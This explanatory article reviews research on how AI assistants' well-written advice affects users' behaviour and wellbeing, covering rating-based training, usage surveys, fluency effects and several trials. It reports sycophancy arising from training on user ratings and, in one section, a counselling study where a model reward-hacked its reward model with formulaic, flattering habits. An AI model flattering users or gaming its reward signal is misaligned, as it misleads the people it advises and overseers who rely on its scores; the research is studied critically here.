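# How well-written AI assistant output affects users' habits and wellbeing

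## What does it mean for an assistant's writing to change a user's habits?

An AI assistant is a general-purpose chatbot that replies in writing to questions and requests typed in ordinary language, on almost any subject. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples. Each runs on a large language model, a statistical model that has learned from an enormous body of text which words are likely to follow which. The model is only the core of the product. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface and access to the web. People ask assistants for computer code and help with homework, but also for a plan for the month, a reply to an angry relative or an opinion on a job offer. The replies usually read well, but researchers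 know much less about whether they change how people act or make their lives better.

Developers train an assistant in two broad stages. The model first learns to predict the next word across a vast collection of text. This alone doesn't make it a reliable helper, so developers then tune it towards replies that people prefer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version of this method at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Forty contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the model's alternative replies to the same prompt. A second model learned to predict their rankings, and the team trained the assistant to write replies that the second model predicted would rank highly. One of the paper's illustrative prompts asks for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career. A contractor could judge whether the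 ideas were clear and sensible, but the procedure had no way to check whether they restored anyone's enthusiasm. Developers have since added other signals, such as the rewards for correct answers in mathematics and coding that Bengio and colleagues describe. According to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also uses the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give. Users usually rate a reply before they have acted on it, and training on these ratings can favour text that merely pleases, including sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter a user more than the case warrants.

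### How much of the use is writing and advice

Most of the large-scale figures come from AI companies, since they hold the conversations. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, a team largely from OpenAI, had a language model sort one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations. Roughly 29% of use was "practical guidance", which covers advice fitted to the person asking, such as a workout plan for one runner's goals, but not general facts such as the qualifying times for the Boston Marathon. Writing accounted for 24% in mid-2025, down from 36% a year earlier, and about two-thirds of writing requests asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or otherwise rework text the user supplied. Messages unrelated to paid work rose from 53% to 73% of the total between June 2024 and June 2025. Only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection.

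That 1.9% understates the share of use that concerns people's private lives. The scheme sorts messages by topic, so a worry about a symptom can be counted under health, which is part of practical guidance, and an apology to a sister can be counted under writing. The team also left out conversations that users had deleted, which are probably not a random selection.

*How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), by Claude's developer Anthropic, counts conversations by purpose instead. It draws on a sample of a million conversations from March and April 2026, reduced to about 639,000 from unique users. In about 38,000 of these, or 6%, people asked what they themselves should do in their personal lives. Health and wellness made up 27% of those 38,000 conversations, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%. The 6% is compatible with the 1.9% because it is the share of Claude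 conversations that seek a certain kind of help, while the 1.9% is the share of ChatGPT messages on a certain topic. Both figures depend on a language model's sorting.

The number of people using ChatGPT has grown to more than a billion, by OpenAI's count in *From asking to doing* (2026), but the leading uses are still practical guidance, writing and information-seeking.

One large independent dataset points to more personal use than the company averages do. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, which shares its main title with the OpenAI paper, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected the complete chat histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, a total of 202,590 conversations. In each country, between 55% and 64% of conversations were personal rather than for work or coursework. The share of conversations in which people mainly expressed views or feelings, without asking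 for information or a task, grew over three years from a few percent to roughly a fifth or more. Chatterji and colleagues had applied the same scheme to single messages and classified 11% as expression. The participants in the newer study did paid online micro-work and agreed to share their histories for money, so the figures can't be generalized to their countries.

Requests for emotional support may be a small share of all the messages sent to chatbots, but many people make them. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026. About half used chatbots, and about a quarter used them daily. A chart from the same survey, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (Pew Research Center, 2026), shows that 20% of adults reported using them for medical advice, 10% for emotional support or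 advice and 4% for companionship.

### Four links between a reply and a life

Suppose a freelancer has a project that is going to be two weeks late. She has known this for days and dreads telling the client. One evening she asks an assistant for a message to the client and a recovery plan. Within a minute she has a message that apologises without grovelling and a plan with dates in it.

For that exchange to leave her better off in the way she hopes, four things have to go right:

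1. The text. The message and the plan have to suit her situation. Their fluency, meaning how smooth, clear and well organised they are whatever their truth or usefulness, is the part that shows at a glance.
2. Her judgement of the text. She has to see what is sound in it and what isn't.
3. What she then does. She sends the message and starts on the plan, or she doesn't.
4. How life goes afterwards. The client answers, the work gets finished or drags on, and she sleeps better or worse.

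Each link can fail even when the one before it holds. The message may be right, but she may find it too blunt and ask for a softer version that doesn't mention the delay until the third paragraph. Or she may judge it correctly and intend to send it, but leave it in the chat window until the client writes first. Psychologists call this the intention–behaviour gap, the difference between what people say they will do and what they do. Or she may send it that evening and still lose the client.

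In the third link, we should also distinguish any change in behaviour from a behavioural benefit, which is a change that serves the person's own goals or wellbeing. If the freelancer sends a message promising delivery on a date she cannot meet, the assistant has changed her behaviour, but she has gained at most some short-term relief.

A poorly written reply can also lead to a good outcome. A clumsy draft might irritate a user into writing two honest lines of her own and sending them at once. This is one reason nobody can judge a reply's effect on her life from the quality of its writing.

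Most of the available data stop at the second link. A contractor's ranking or a user's thumbs-up records a judgement, and a transcript preserves the text and sometimes a reaction to it. The researchers at Anthropic say that from chats alone they could not tell how people acted on the guidance, whether it changed anyone's mind, or whom those people would otherwise have asked, and they propose follow-up interviews. Surveys do reach the fourth link, but only through people's own opinion of it. When Gottfried and colleagues asked Americans what chatbots do for them, three in ten said that chatbots help their productivity, while few reported any effect, good or bad, on their happiness or relationships. People can say how they feel this week, but they can't easily know how they would have felt without the assistant.

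### When one evening becomes a habit

In psychology, a habit is an action that a familiar situation triggers more or less automatically because the person has repeated it in that situation many times. Repetition alone does not make an action a habit, since someone may file a tax return every January for thirty years and still have to make themselves do it each time.

"Habit" can mean two things here. One is the habit of turning to the assistant, where the cue might be a freelancer's first twinge of dread about an awkward email. The other is her usual way of handling things like deadlines and bad news, whether or not she uses a chatbot. An assistant could change the second kind of habit without becoming a habit itself, if it helped her through a few difficult messages and she then managed alone.

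Usage figures are evidence only about the first kind, and the evidence is weak. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, people sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The count of task types is cumulative, so it cannot fall. The rise in messages is equally consistent with growing habit and growing usefulness.

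Negative reinforcement, in which an action becomes more frequent because it removes something unpleasant, can turn a single evening into a pattern. The term comes from the research tradition of B. F. Skinner, the American psychologist who studied how consequences shape behaviour. "Negative" refers to the removal and doesn't imply punishment or harm. Taking a tablet for a headache works this way, and usually does no damage. In the freelancer's case, the unpleasant thing is dread. It eases when the draft she asked for appears, whether or not she sends it, and she is a little more likely to ask again the next time the dread rises.

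That can lead to avoidance, which means escaping or postponing something unpleasant for immediate relief while the problem remains. If the freelancer polishes a message and never sends it, the client still doesn't know the project is late, and the conversation she dreads gets harder each day. She may be slow to notice that she is avoiding it because redrafting, unlike watching television, looks and feels like work on the problem. Waiting a day to find out how late the project will be is not avoidance if it makes the message better.

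The recovery plan carries a different risk, overcommitment. Here that means taking on more than one's time and energy allow, though researchers on work stress sometimes use the word for a lasting trait, an inability to let go of work. Suppose the plan offers the client a new delivery date, a daily progress report and a free extra as an apology. Each item is reasonable and the plan as a whole sounds responsible, but it may need sixty hours in a week when she has thirty.

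Perfectionism combines very high standards with a tendency to judge one's own worth by whether one meets them. A freelancer who isn't a perfectionist asks an assistant for a second draft because the first got a date wrong, while a perfectionist asks for a twelfth and feels no safer than she did after the second. She is afraid of what the client will think of her, and rewording can't settle that. When she had to write every version herself, tiredness would have stopped her at some point, but now she can get another draft from an assistant in a few seconds.

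All of these are possible mechanisms, presented without evidence that they occur. Each account is coherent, but so is a happier one in which she sends the first draft, the client doesn't mind, and she dreads the next such message less.

### How researchers tell an effect from a coincidence

To choose between such accounts, researchers have to measure something at the fourth link, usually wellbeing, which is how a person feels and functions. No single number captures it. Studies use questionnaires for mood, life satisfaction, loneliness, or symptoms such as those of anxiety. A person can improve on one of these without changing on another, so a finding about "wellbeing" means little unless the reader knows which scale the study used.

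The simplest thing to look for is a correlation, a tendency for two measurements to rise or fall together across people. Suppose a survey found that heavy users of assistants are lonelier than light users. Heavy use might make people lonely, lonely people might turn to assistants, or something else, such as losing a job, might cause both. Similarly, freelancers with late projects presumably ask assistants for more apologetic messages than freelancers who are on time, but this wouldn't show that the messages cause the delays.

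Randomisation deals with this by assigning participants to groups by chance, so that the groups are similar on average at the start, even in respects that nobody thought to measure. A later difference too large to put down to luck is then good evidence that the assignment caused it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one, and enforced this by blocking access to more than thirty assistants. They point out that comparing people who happen to use assistants with people who don't cannot separate the effect of the assistant from existing differences in social life. Random assignment still has limits. The participants knew which group they were in, and all of them had been willing to stop for $40 a week, which may not be true of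 the people most attached to their assistant.

The remaining question is how big a difference is. Scales differ in length and wording, so researchers often divide the gap between the two group averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average. The result is the effect size *d*:

*d* = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

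If one group averages 6.4 on a ten-point scale of life satisfaction, the other averages 6.0, and the standard deviation is 2, then *d* is 0.2. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed rough labels for *d*, with 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. When *d* is 0.2 and scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the better-off group outscores a random person from the other group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

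Zhao and colleagues' main result was that loneliness fell by about 0.10 standard deviations more among those who stopped for two weeks than among those who stopped for a day. That average could come from nearly everyone feeling very slightly less lonely, or from a few people feeling much less lonely while the rest noticed no change.

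## Why can well-written advice seem more useful than it is?

When the freelancer reads the message an assistant has drafted, she can't yet know how her client will take it, so she has to judge it by the text and what she knows of the client. She notices how easily any text reads without having to try. Psychologists call this feeling of ease processing fluency, and fluent writing tends to produce it in the reader.

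### Ease of reading as a clue

People treat how easily they can take in a statement as a clue to whether it is true. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, had students rate plausible statements in three sessions, two weeks apart. The students grew more confident in the statements that were repeated in every session, whether they were true or false. Repetition makes a statement easier to take in, but the students might also have believed the repeated statements because they seemed to come from several sources. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, therefore changed only the colour of the print. Participants judged statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" true slightly more often when the colour stood out well from the background.

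Readers also judge the author by how easy a text is to read. In *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (2006), Oppenheimer replaced plain words with longer ones in several kinds of text, and readers thought less of the supposed authors. A hard-to-read font had the same effect. But when the print was faint because the printer was obviously low on toner, readers stopped holding the difficulty against the author and even overcorrected. So people can discount how easy a text feels to read when they know the cause is irrelevant. Users might do the same with AI advice if they keep in mind that assistants write smoothly about everything, though Oppenheimer's experiments didn't involve AI.

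The closest test with a language model's output concerns the length of explanations. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people in the United States saw models' answers to exam-style or trivia questions and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. Given one correct and one incorrect answer at random, they rated the correct one higher only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities, which users don't normally see, were higher for the correct answer about 75 to 78% of the time.

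In another experiment, the same answer came with a long explanation, a short one, or only a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". For one model, the median length was 115 words for the long explanations and 34 for the short ones. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

A long text takes more work to read, so length isn't the same as ease. Perhaps people take the presence of reasons as a good sign. The questions also had correct answers that most participants didn't know, and the models are now old. Deferring to the models wasn't foolish, because when participants overrode the model in the multiple-choice experiments, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. The freelancer is in a better position than the participants because she knows her client and the assistant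 doesn't.

### Following an explanation and understanding it

A clear explanation can also mislead people about how well they understand something. In *The misunderstood limits of folk science*, Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to write out step by step how each one works. People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the devices. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth.

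The participants weren't reading explanations, so applying the finding to assistants is an inference, though a fairly natural one. People usually discover that they don't understand something when they get stuck, and a reader who is following a good explanation seldom gets stuck. The freelancer may feel she understands four reasons why her project fell behind and still be unable to give her client any of them on the phone.

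There is more direct evidence about how people judge work they have done with an assistant. In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser* (2026), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues had 246 people use ChatGPT on twenty logic problems from the American law school admission test. The participants scored about three points higher than a comparison population who had worked without it, but overestimated their own scores by about four points. People also overrate themselves without AI, so the assistant can't account for the whole overestimate.

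Some errors never come to light in the conversation. For *A paradox of AI fluency* (where "fluency" means the user's skill with AI), Potts and Sudhof (2026) had language models label about 27,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 to 2025. Their main analysis covers roughly 21,000 of these, leaving out two unusual groups. A failure was invisible if the conversation seemed to end well but had not succeeded. Invisible failures made up 85.6% of all failures among the least skilled users, compared with 22.1% among the most skilled.

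The difference between skilled and unskilled users is smaller than it looks. Skilled users attempted harder tasks, and 64% of their conversations contained some failure, against 24% for the least skilled. Multiplying these rates by the share of failures that were invisible gives invisible failures in about 14% of the skilled users' conversations and 21% of the least skilled users'. The labels also overlap, because questioning a reply both counts towards a user's skill and makes a failure visible. Still, a user accepting every reply is little evidence that the advice was good.

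A finished draft can feel like progress even when nothing has changed for the client. *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) describes a related finding about intentions that serve an identity, such as being a dedicated professional. People are less likely to carry out such an intention once others have noticed it, apparently because the attention already makes them feel like that sort of person. An assistant's warm reply to a plan might have the same effect, but it is not yet known whether a chatbot counts as an audience.

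### From intending to doing

Even if the freelancer understands the advice and fully intends to follow it, they may not do so, a problem known as the intention–behaviour gap. Researchers had known for decades that people who intend to do something are more likely to do it, but this is a correlation. To find out what happens when someone deliberately strengthens an intention, Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, collected 47 experiments that randomly assigned people to a treatment or comparison group, succeeded in changing intentions, and then measured behaviour.

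On average, the treatments changed intentions by *d* = 0.66 and behaviour by *d* = 0.36. If we again assume that scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen person from the treated group would outscore one from the comparison group about 68% of the time on intention and 60% on behaviour.

Even the 0.36 may overstate how much intentions change behaviour. Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, point to 15 additional studies in the same analysis whose treatments hardly changed intentions (*d* = 0.07) but still changed behaviour by 0.20. These studies tested different treatments, so one can't simply subtract the 0.20 from the 0.36, but some of the change in behaviour evidently had other causes, such as greater confidence.

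The size of the gap depends on the behaviour. A later analysis of 11 experiments on physical activity found an effect of 0.45 on intention but only 0.15 on behaviour, while another, of 25 experiments on activity and healthy eating, found 0.64 and 0.41. In Webb and Sheeran's data, the effect on behaviour was smaller when researchers followed people for longer than about eleven weeks, when people had little control over the behaviour, and when the behaviour was one people tend to do by habit.

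Conner and Norman also distinguish between believing that an action is worthwhile and expecting it to feel good. When researchers analyse both together and control for past behaviour, only the expected feeling predicts change. A well-argued reply mainly affects the belief. It can convince the freelancer that telling the client today is wise without making it seem any less unpleasant.

People fail to act on their intentions for ordinary reasons. Sheeran and Webb cite an experiment in which 8% of young, healthy participants forgot an intended action after a five-second delay, and 24% did when something else divided their attention. People also miss the right moment, have second thoughts or avoid checking their progress. In one study, people who strongly intended to go to a psychotherapy appointment were more likely to miss it if they were worried about it.

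One remedy is to decide in advance when to act, using an if-then plan, or implementation intention, that ties the action to a cue, such as "If I have opened my laptop on Tuesday morning, then I will send the message before I read anything else." In *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*, Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006) pooled 94 tests and found an average effect of *d* = 0.65 on reaching goals.

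The estimate has since come down. Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer (2025) pooled 642 tests in *The when and how of planning* and found effects from 0.27 to 0.66, depending on the kind of outcome. According to The Behavioral Scientist's summary of that analysis, *implementation intentions*, the effect on behaviour is 0.27, and one correction for publication bias lowers the average across all outcomes from 0.36 to 0.15.

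An assistant can write such a plan in seconds. But these plans had larger effects when people were highly motivated and rehearsed them, and an assistant can't supply the motivation or do the rehearsing for the user.

### An invented example with 100 users

Suppose 100 people read a piece of advice and 60 intend to follow it. Of them, 30 act on it, and 12 of those end up better off. If a better-written version persuades 70 people to intend to follow it, and the later rates stay the same, 35 act on it and 14 end up better off.

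| | Original text | Better text | Original text, more follow-through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intend to act | 60 | 70 | 60 |
| Act | 30 | 35 | 36 |
| Benefit | 12 | 14 | about 14 |

Every figure for the better text is a sixth higher than for the original, so the improvement is real. But anyone who asked people straight after they read it would count ten more successes, only two of which last to the end. In the last column, the wording stays the same and the share of people who act on their intention rises from 50% to 60%, perhaps because of a reminder. This helps slightly more people than the better text does, but a rating taken straight after reading would not show it.

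The shares of people who act and benefit may not stay the same. The ten people won over by the better prose may be less committed than the first sixty. If only two of them act, about 13 people benefit in total. But clearer instructions could raise the share who act. The worst case is an attractive rewrite of weaker advice. If 35 people act but only 30% of them benefit, instead of 40%, 10 or 11 are better off, which is fewer than with the original text.

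It is realistic to assume that half of people follow through on exercise, but that figure isn't an estimate for advice from assistants. In a British trial, most participants said they had followed the assistant's advice.

### What ratings reward

Developers who train an assistant on people's ratings face the freelancer's problem on a larger scale. OpenAI's method uses a second model, called a reward model, to score replies by predicting what people will prefer. This model can come to score replies too highly for agreeing with the user or for being polished.

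Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, most of them from the company Sword Health, studied this in counselling in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026). They trained a language model to write the next reply to a patient, using a reward model based on the preferences of clinical psychologists. As a separate check, they used MindEval, a test in which one language model plays the patient for ten turns and another scores the counsellor from 1 to 6.

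During training, the reward model's score kept rising, but the MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and then fell to an average of 3.39 over the last quarter of the run. Researchers call it reward hacking when a score rises but the quality it is meant to measure doesn't improve or gets worse.

For a second run, the team had another language model read samples of the replies every five training steps, look for flaws that went with high scores, and write a penalty for each. The formula for the training signal became:

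reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalised behaviours in the reply

This run scored slightly lower with the reward model but higher on MindEval, at 3.84. The twenty penalties cover habits such as elaborately paraphrasing the patient, explaining unasked how a technique affects the nervous system, asking several questions at once, and telling patients they have had an insight before they have claimed one. Without penalties, over 90% of the final replies showed at least one of these habits, and the average reply showed more than four.

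In one of the published examples, a patient who had hoped to stay calm admits that irritation "kinda took over". The model trained without penalties praises the patient for noticing the triggers, lists them, mentions a family brunch that morning and offers a choice of three techniques. The model trained with penalties asks what happened when the irritation took over. The longer reply looks much more helpful on the page.

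The experiment does not show that the longer reply is worse for a patient. No real patients took part, and a language model, not a clinician, classified the flaws. Its instructions named length and stacked questions as typical flaws, so it was likely to find them. Restating what someone has said is also a standard counselling technique, and the team accepts that such a habit may be harmless until it appears in most replies.

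The marks suggest a more modest reading, that the replies became much more formulaic but only slightly less competent. Between the peak and the end of the run without penalties, the mark for natural, unformulaic communication fell from 3.29 to 2.52, while the mark for clinical accuracy and competence fell from 3.66 to 3.54.

Baldo and colleagues then tried to repair the reward model by adding about 15,000 comparisons that favoured replies without the flaws. The MindEval mark again rose and then fell, and the new penalties mostly applied to different habits. Ratings evidently carry useful information, since the marks improved at first, but training hard against them also teaches the model easy ways to score well. How far this happens in ChatGPT or Claude is unclear, because their developers combine many signals.

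### When good writing is a fair sign

Good writing is still useful, because people understand and remember clear instructions better, and a usable draft removes an obstacle. Sheeran and Webb report that people carry out more of their intentions when the action is easier. Specific goals also lead to better performance than general ones such as "do your best", and many intentions fail because nobody did the preparation. For the freelancer, writing the first draft may have been the hardest part of telling the client, and the assistant has done that.

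Explaining a difficult thing clearly takes a person knowledge and time, so a clear letter from an accountant used to be modest evidence that the accountant was careful. An AI assistant writes just as smoothly when it is wrong, so smooth writing from an assistant is a much weaker sign of good advice.

Fluency is still a fair sign of usefulness when the user wants the text itself. If the freelancer asks for a shorter version of her own paragraph, she can see whether it is shorter and still says what she meant. Fluency is also of some use when clear writing exposes mistakes. If a recovery plan lists dates and hours, she can add up the hours and find that they don't fit into the week, which a vaguer plan would have hidden.

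Wording can also indicate how confident the model is, if the developer makes it match the model's own uncertainty. Steyvers and colleagues found that people trusted an answer less when it came with "I am not sure". When the researchers kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal probability, participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers were no more accurate, because knowing that the model was probably wrong didn't tell them the right answer.

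## Does following an assistant's advice improve people's wellbeing?

When people judge advice without knowing who wrote it, they often prefer an assistant's to a stranger's. For *When AI Gives Advice* (2026), Kumar, Chahal and colleagues took 50 posts from r/getdisciplined, a Reddit forum where people ask strangers for help with self-discipline. They kept two human replies to each post, the highest-voted one and one at the 90th percentile, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5 answer the same post. Then 161 raters read unlabelled replies and marked, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed with six statements about each one. The statements were that the reply was likely to work, was clear and thorough, was supportive, was tailored to the person, aimed more to please than to guide, and came from a source the rater would ask again. Raters also ranked the four replies to each post twice, first overall and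 then by how much they would help in the long run.

Both models' replies scored higher than even the top-voted human replies, and the gap widened when raters considered the long run. GPT-4o scored slightly better than the newer GPT-5 on every item except the one about pleasing. Raters preferred the models' replies even though they flagged them as AI-written far more often than the human replies.

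The paper calls its raters experts but concedes that they may not technically be. They were online survey workers who reported jobs such as teacher, recruiter, counsellor or personal trainer. A bigger problem is that nobody followed up with the people who wrote the posts. Even for the ranking of long-run benefit, raters were told to imagine that the person followed the advice consistently for months, so the ranking doesn't account for people who intend to follow advice but don't.

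In a second study, 49 raters compared edited replies to 25 of the posts. For one version, a model revised the top human reply under instructions to keep the writer's voice and make only small changes. The average length still rose from 113 words to 317, and raters ranked this version best overall. For another version, the model made the changes that raters in the first study had asked for. These replies averaged 120 words and came last in both rankings. The longer replies may have contained better advice, but the result also fits Steyvers and colleagues' finding that longer explanations make people more confident in an answer without making them better at judging it.

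### A trial that went back to the people who got the advice

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) asked people what they had done in the weeks since a conversation with GPT-4o. Most of the team work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI. In July 2025 they recruited 2,302 adults who broadly matched the UK population. Each participant filled in questionnaires about mood and wellbeing, chose to discuss health, careers or relationships, and answered 16 questions to help them settle on a specific topic. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to one of nine groups for the 20-minute conversation.

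In eight of the groups, people talked about the problem they had chosen. These groups differed in the instructions that GPT-4o received, which varied in three ways:

- whether the instructions stressed safety, using ideas from psychological therapies, or kept this to a minimum;
- whether they asked for concrete, actionable advice or general advice;
- whether they included the participant's personal details and questionnaire answers.

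Each of the three factors had two options, making eight combinations. This 2×2×2 design lets researchers estimate each factor's effect from the whole sample of advice-seekers. The ninth group, an active control, talked to GPT-4o about a hobby or interest, so that any difference would come from discussing a personal problem and not from chatting with an AI for 20 minutes.

Everyone repeated the questionnaires straight after the conversation, and about 95% did so again two to three weeks later. By then, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. So did 59.5% of the hobby group, to whom GPT-4o had still given about 0.4 pieces of advice per exchange.

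Only one of the three factors, personal details, detectably changed how many people followed the advice, raising the share from 73.6% to 77.7%. Instructing GPT-4o to give concrete advice had no detectable effect, but this may have been a weak test because the instruction hardly changed how often it gave advice. More than 60% of people followed even high-stakes suggestions, which a language model identified by grading how consequential, hard to reverse and time-consuming the advice was. People followed advice more often when the replies flattered them, but this finding came from an exploratory analysis, and the trial's overall measure of sycophancy was not linked to following advice.

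The team combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety, sleep, physical symptoms, social life, feelings about work, and general mood and life satisfaction into a single wellbeing score. Straight after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem had fared slightly worse than the hobby group (β = −0.09, 95% interval −0.15 to −0.03), where β is the estimated gap between the groups in how much their scores had changed. By the follow-up, the gap had almost disappeared (β = −0.02, interval −0.07 to 0.04). If the score has a standard deviation of about 1, as is usual for this kind of measure, β can be read roughly like *d*, and the interval at follow-up would rule out even a small average benefit from discussing a problem rather than a hobby.

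The first result, −0.09, is a difference between two groups. It does not mean that people felt worse than before they started, although the paper's summary calls it a temporary reduction in wellbeing. Luettgau and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the hobby conversations, which briefly improved people's wellbeing.

### Did the people who followed the advice do better?

Among trial participants who had discussed a problem, those who followed the advice improved by 0.11 more on the trial's wellbeing measure at follow-up than those who didn't. This difference alone doesn't show that following the advice improved their wellbeing.

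Two findings give reason to doubt that following the advice improved wellbeing. People who followed advice about their hobbies showed a gap at least as large (0.17). The followers were also slightly ahead immediately after the conversation, by 0.05 in the advice groups and 0.13 in the hobby group, before anyone could have acted on the advice. At least part of the difference must therefore come from the people or the conversations. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that motivated people may both act on advice and feel better, or that some participants report both because they think the researchers expect it. The effect could also run the other way, if people who happen to have a good fortnight find the energy to follow advice.

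However, the comparison between the advice groups and the hobby group is a poor test of this question too. Suppose that following advice really did raise wellbeing by the full 0.11. The advice groups contained about 16 percentage points more followers than the hobby group, so the extra followers would raise the group's average by only

0.16 × 0.11 ≈ 0.02

The trial could not have detected a difference that small. It gives good evidence that one conversation about a personal problem does no more for average wellbeing than one about a hobby, but it doesn't show whether people who follow the advice benefit from it. To find out, researchers would need to randomly vary how likely people are to follow the advice, perhaps by sending reminders to half of them.

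Personalised advice raised wellbeing at follow-up by 0.05 compared with advice given without personal details. Four percentage points more people followed it, but by the same calculation, that could account for less than a tenth of the gain. Perhaps advice is better when it suits the person, or people feel less exposed when the assistant already knows something about them. People who got personalised advice ended up with the same level of wellbeing as the hobby group.

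The trial has other limits. Participants self-reported whether they had followed the advice. They had one conversation with one model, in one country, and were paid to pick a problem from a list, unlike the freelancer, who opens the assistant because a client is waiting. There was also no comparison group that had no conversation, so we can't tell whether both kinds of conversation helped a little or neither did, although scores returned roughly to where they had started. The wellbeing score is also so broad that it could miss some benefits. Someone who finally makes a dental appointment on an assistant's advice may be better off without sleeping better or enjoying work more.

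The conversations were also safer than they would have been with an ordinary chatbot, because a separate model checked every reply before the participant saw it and had GPT-4o rewrite any that looked harmful. After reviewing the flagged replies by hand, the researchers judged that 0.09% of all GPT-4o's replies were potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one of these. The estimate leaves out harmful replies that the filter missed, and it depends on a definition of harm that experts found hard to apply. When they graded sample replies to train the filter, their agreement ranged from slight to fair, and the team dropped the least consistent graders and the most disputed examples.

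An average can also hide people who get worse. Between 6% and 8% of participants in each group had markedly worse symptoms of depression or anxiety by the follow-up, but the rates were similar whether they had discussed a problem or a hobby. There was no untreated group, so it is hard to know how many would have got worse anyway.

### When there is a right answer

Wellbeing has no correct answers to check against, and people can be wrong about whether they took advice. Medical decisions are easier to assess. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK short descriptions of a patient in everyday life. Participants had to imagine they were the patient, choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had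 agreed on the right action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the last group used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

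On their own, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in about a third of cases or fewer, and the odds of naming one were 1.76 times higher in the group without an assistant. The models alone identified the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using a model did so at most about 44% of the time, no better than people without one.

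The transcripts show that much of the models' knowledge was lost at two points. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, well below their score when they saw the full description. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out information the model needed, and only seven of those users supplied more later. Patients often don't know which symptoms matter, and a doctor would ask about them. Second, users had trouble choosing among the suggestions. The models offered an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and the users' final lists were hardly more accurate. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

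The models were partly at fault. Two users sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room, though either reply could have been well written.

Nobody in the experiment was ill, and fear might make a real patient more careful or less. The researchers measured decisions, not health or wellbeing, and a correct decision is only one step towards improving wellbeing. The data also come from 2024, and assistants have improved a great deal since. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but say it is unclear whether real users would do better with them. They had reason to be cautious, because when language models played the patients, they named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than people had with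 the same assistants.

Raters can prefer an assistant's advice while its users gain little, partly because raters and users have different tasks. In Kumar and colleagues' study, the models answered a complete written post and the raters judged a complete written answer. A freelancer who asks an assistant about a client has to decide what to tell it, and then which of its suggestions to trust.

### Trials that found a benefit

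Flourish is a mobile app built around Sunnie, a chatbot that runs on several language models. Users report how they feel, talk to Sunnie about it, and then get a suggested activity, such as writing in a journal, going for a walk or complimenting someone. The app rewards use with badges and streaks and sends a weekly summary. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a six-week trial of the app with 486 students at three US colleges in autumn 2024. The researchers randomly assigned students either to use the app at least twice a week or to wait for access until the trial ended.

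By the sixth week, students with the app reported more positive feelings than those without it (*d* = 0.33, up from 0.23 in the fourth week). Their loneliness also fell faster, and their sense of belonging and resilience grew. Their scores for mindfulness and flourishing (a sense that life has purpose and is going well) mostly held steady, while the other group's fell. The app had no detectable effect on negative feelings, depression, anxiety, stress or confidence in academic work.

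Three of the authors have a stake in the result. The first two are employees and board members of the company that makes Flourish, and the third advises it and owns shares. The researchers who recruited students and collected the data declared no such interests, and the team registered the trial in advance, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards.

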